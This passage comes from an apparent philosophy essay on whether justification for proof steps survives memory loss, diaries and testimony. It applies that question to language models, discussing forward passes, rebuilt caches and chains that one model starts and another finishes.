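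Now suppose he has forgotten everything and reads both conclusions in his diary, but not the reasons he noted beside them. He has no evidence that favours either entry, so it would be irrational to accept the Monday entry and suspend judgment about the other. Yet that would be reasonable if only the Monday belief were justified, so Barnett concludes that the two beliefs are now equally justified. He says the same of someone who hears one claim from Sherlock, who is reliable, and another from Clouseau, who isn't, and has no evidence about which of them to trust.

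The detective wrote the diary himself, and he alone is to blame for any careless entry, but he is no better placed than the chief. So a lasting person isn't enough to preserve justification, even if one is necessary.

In Barnett's view, what matters is why the thinker now holds the belief. Memory normally maintains a belief together with its reasons, so a man's reasons for believing that his friend is called Tom don't change each time he thinks of the name. But after the detective forgets, he forms a new belief for a new reason, namely that he found it in his diary.

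Barnett deliberately keeps to easy cases, in which the thinker still has the original reasons stored in memory. An example is a lemma the prover established this afternoon and whose proof she could still go through. If she has forgotten the proof, it is less clear that its steps are still her reasons. Barnett allows that comparing memory with a diary may help explain these harder cases.

Longworth's *Preserving Reasons* (2021) agrees with Barnett about memory but is less sure about testimony. Longworth points out that a listener may acquire a speaker's reasons by accepting what the speaker says. If so, the person who believes Sherlock may end up with better reasons than Clouseau could have given her, even if she had no better reasons beforehand. The obvious objection is that she would form the belief before having the reasons that support it. Longworth questions whether reasons always have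 to come first and concludes that the view remains possible.

Memory avoids this problem because the believer keeps reasons that she already had. Longworth compares this with curtains that keep their colour. The scarlet of one pair can't move to another pair, and it can't last through a period when the curtains are vanilla. On this view, a belief is retained only if the same believer holds it without interruption.

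### Where the mind ends

Barnett distinguishes memory from a diary by what is inside the mind, so his conclusions depend on where the mind ends. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the mind can extend beyond the body. Their example is Otto, who has severe memory loss and writes everything in a notebook. In Barnett's version, Otto learns from a trusted source on Monday that a museum is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and the source. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address without checking where he got it.

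Clark and Chalmers would say that Otto believed on Tuesday that the museum was on 53rd Street, because his notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Barnett is sceptical but accepts that if they are right, Otto's reason for the belief is what his source told him, not the fact that he found the address in his notebook. The notebook would then preserve his justification as memory does.

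Other philosophers count less as part of the mind. Descartes thought that most memories are folds in the brain and therefore outside the mind. John Pollock rejected this separation of mind and brain, but he counted only what a person is thinking at the moment among her reasons. On his view, a thinker's reasons at the end of a long argument are a few late lemmas and the fact that she seems to remember establishing them. Barnett answers that people's beliefs are part of their minds even when they aren't thinking about them. Someone who still believes every step of an argument therefore has the whole argument in mind in the sense that matters for justification.

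This is a good answer to Pollock, though it wouldn't have satisfied Descartes, who wanted the prover to *see* that each step follows. It also secures the thousand-line proof only as long as the prover still believes every step.

### What lasts through a chain-of-thought

Burge and Barnett wrote about people and other animals, so to apply their arguments to a language model, we need something that could take the thinker's place. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates, using ideas about psychological continuity to ask which processes in a language model would belong to the same mind. They note that the question makes sense even for someone who regards talk of a model's mind as a useful fiction.

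The weights last longest, but they don't change during a conversation, so they hold no record of what the model wrote at line 3. The same weights may also be in use at the same time to prove for one user that √2 is irrational and to write a story for another in which √2 is rational. If all these steps belonged to one thinker, a de se marker wouldn't distinguish the prover's lemma from a line of the story.

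The hardware is no better a candidate for the lasting reasoner, because a conversation may run on a server in New York, then one in Texas and then one in California, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the "virtual instance", their term for the model as it works on one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

Jonathan Birch argues that successive forward passes share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little for a persisting thinker. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries much more information from one pass to the next. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

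The amount of information passed along can't settle whether there is one reasoner, since a video call carries far more than a letter but still connects two people. Another example is better evidence for a single reasoner. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Later passes were thus carrying out a plan that an earlier one had formed. But a brother who posts his sister's letter may also be carrying out her plan, so the example doesn't show that a single thinker both formed the plan and carried it out.

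If Birch is right that each forward pass is separate, no single pass proves that √2 is irrational, because the proof takes about two hundred passes. Longworth raises a similar difficulty for theories on which believers exist only for a moment. Each believer's reasons would lapse before the next believer formed its belief. A reductionist could still count a connected series of passes as one thinker.

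Language models have something like a de se marker. The software labels which parts of the context the model wrote, and *Self-Correction Bench* found that models are less likely to correct errors in those parts than in text from someone else. But the label is attached to a position in the text, regardless of who produced the words there. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave a model reasoning that had been written for a different history, the model often acted on that reasoning as if it were its own.

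This differs from memory as Shoemaker described it. If a model writes "I showed above that p is even" after such a swap, it is wrong about who showed it, even though its record of the text is perfect. The context therefore gives a model quasi-memory at best. It is evidence that the line came from somewhere, but not that the model itself derived it.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates that tie the mind to a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. Prompts can sometimes push a model into a different persona mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that whether a model represents a claim as true depends partly on its current persona. If so, a change of persona could stop a model from representing a lemma as true while leaving every entry in the cache unchanged.

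### A cache rebuilt on another server

Suppose a model has reached line 3 of the √2 proof when the user interrupts with a question, and the software sends it to another server. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the new server usually rebuilds the cache instead of copying it, because copying takes a lot of resources. The same model processes the transcript again and gets the same entries, apart from small rounding differences.

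They see two ways to understand this. Each server may host its own virtual instance, and the later one first reconstructs the earlier one's history. Or there may be one virtual instance throughout, whose internal states lapse and are then restored. The question would not arise if the software copied the cache.

If the same instance persists throughout, it meets Burge's requirement of a lasting thinker, but there is still a gap in what it retains. Until the new cache is ready, the text may be all that remains. On Longworth's picture of retention, the warrant lapses during that gap unless the stored transcript is part of the instance's memory, as Clark and Chalmers think Otto's notebook is part of his.

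If there are two instances, Burge would have to deny that the later one preserves the earlier one's warrant, though the later one might acquire a warrant of its own. Rebuilding the cache reruns the computations for every line, and Beckmann and Butlin point out that this will reproduce any mental states those computations produced the first time. The later instance is therefore more like someone who works through a written proof than someone who takes the writer's word for it. It is also better placed than a copy of a prover who comes into existence at line 900, since the copy has never gone through the proof.

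Unlike working through a proof afresh, the repeated computation runs over words that are already fixed. If the software picked an improbable token at line 3 that made the line wrong, the repeated computation may again give the right word a higher probability, but the wrong one stays in the text. At best, then, the later instance has a warrant only for the lines that its own computation supports.

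Shoemaker would find this case easy, because the weights are the same and the states are nearly the same. A de se* marker could therefore tie the steps to the whole series of instances, however many there were.

Barnett would have to ask why the model writes line 7. The rebuilt entries are almost identical to the old ones, so they lead to almost identical predictions. It would be odd to say that on the first server the reason for line 7 is the earlier steps, but on the second it is their presence in a transcript. He could say that rebuilding the entries restored the reasons along with the conclusions, whereas the detective doesn't recover his reasons when he reads only the conclusions in his diary.

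A language model can also fail to preserve justification. Models trained with Memento became less accurate when Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the cached entries for the models' summaries without the original reasoning. A server that had only the summaries would give the model its earlier conclusions without all of the information that supported them.

### A chain that another model finishes

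Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a standard model to one trained to reason at length. The new model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them, so it has to build its own from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that if the switch happened just after "His hunger", the new model might plan a different ending and write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit."

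Chalmers would say that the same individual, which he calls a thread, continues through the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind replaces another, because the old states disappear all at once and new ones with largely different content take their place.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested how well a weaker model can finish a chain that a stronger one started. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening part of a chain written by either Qwen3-32B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. As little as a fifth of the chain clearly improved its accuracy, and it solved problems that it had not solved before. Chains from both models helped, though those from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family, helped more. Older Qwen models, not trained to write long chains, showed similar gains when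 they completed partial solutions by the much larger Qwen3-235B.

So a chain can be useful without one model writing all of it. Whether the second model has a warrant for the steps it takes over is a different matter, and it depends on what the model does with them. An AIME problem from 1989, which Bachmann and colleagues use as an illustration, asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. It becomes easy with the identity

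n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Putting n = 28 gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Finding the identity takes ingenuity, but checking it takes only a line of algebra. If the second model checks the identity, it has its own justification for it, but if it merely uses the identity, it relies on the first model. The experiment measured final answers, which would be the same in either case. For a lemma whose proof takes ten thousand tokens, checking would take much more work, and the difference would matter more.

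If Beckmann and Butlin are right that the switch between models brings in a new mind, Burge would have to say that no warrant is preserved across it. The second model might still be entitled to accept the earlier lines, as a person is entitled to accept what others tell her, but this is different from being entitled to rely on memory. If the thread is the thinker, Burge's objection no longer applies, but we would then have to explain how a thinker retains a step when nearly all of its internal states have changed.

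Shoemaker's reply helps less here than with the rebuilt cache. The survivor among his Parfit people is mentally continuous with the original in the way a person normally is with her younger self, but a model that goes on to write "habit" has lost its predecessor's plan. Unless enough of the earlier states carry over, a de se* marker has no quareer to refer to.

For Barnett, an unchecked chain from another model is like the claims of Sherlock and Clouseau. Bachmann and colleagues found that models sometimes guess. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length and then gave the answer 80, which its reasoning didn't support. Suppose the first model derived one lemma in a chain and guessed another, and the text doesn't show which is which. A second model that checks neither has equally good grounds for both. Longworth might accept that the second model can acquire the first model's reasons for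 the derived lemma, but he discusses people who believe what they are told, and it is uncertain whether a model does this.

### A dead colleague's proof

People also finish proofs that others began. Suppose a mathematician dies after writing 600 lines of a 900-line proof. A colleague finds the manuscript and writes the rest, using the lemma from line 40.

If she works through his 600 lines and understands them, she has her own warrant for each line. From then on she relies on her memory as any prover does. Burge, Shoemaker and Barnett can all agree that she has demonstrated the theorem, even though she needed the dead man's work to find the proof.

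The theories matter more if she accepts his lemmas unchecked. On Burge's original view of testimony, she could know them a priori on their author's word. Burge gave up that view after concluding that when a reader misperceives the words, her warrant can survive only because people may presume that their perception is generally reliable. On his later view, her warrant for the theorem is at least slightly empirical, even though she derived the last 300 lines herself.

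Burge's critics have no reason to treat the woman with the dead man's manuscript more generously. Shoemaker loosened the requirement of a single person to cover cases in which one person's mental life continues as another's. The manuscript doesn't give her the dead man's mental life, so she doesn't even quasi-remember proving the lemma at line 40.

Barnett would compare her with the chief of police. If she skipped the proofs of two lemmas, and one proof is sound and the other faulty, she is equally justified in believing both lemmas, and her justification depends on what she knows about her colleague's work. She would be no better justified if she had written the manuscript herself twenty years ago and forgotten it.

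The two mathematicians may together have proved the theorem, since between them they went through every step. Longworth considers the idea that a pair of people can hold a belief or a reason jointly, but he points out that neither member need have what the pair has. So even if the pair proved the theorem, the survivor may know it partly on trust.

She also doesn't know about any doubts her colleague didn't write down. If he began to suspect the lemma at line 40 the night before he died, a clean manuscript wouldn't show it, whereas a prover who doubts her own lemma at night will usually remember the doubt in the morning. Something similar may happen when one model takes over from another. If the first model's cache held signs of uncertainty that never reached the text, rebuilding the cache with the same weights would largely restore them, but a model with different weights might not produce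 them.
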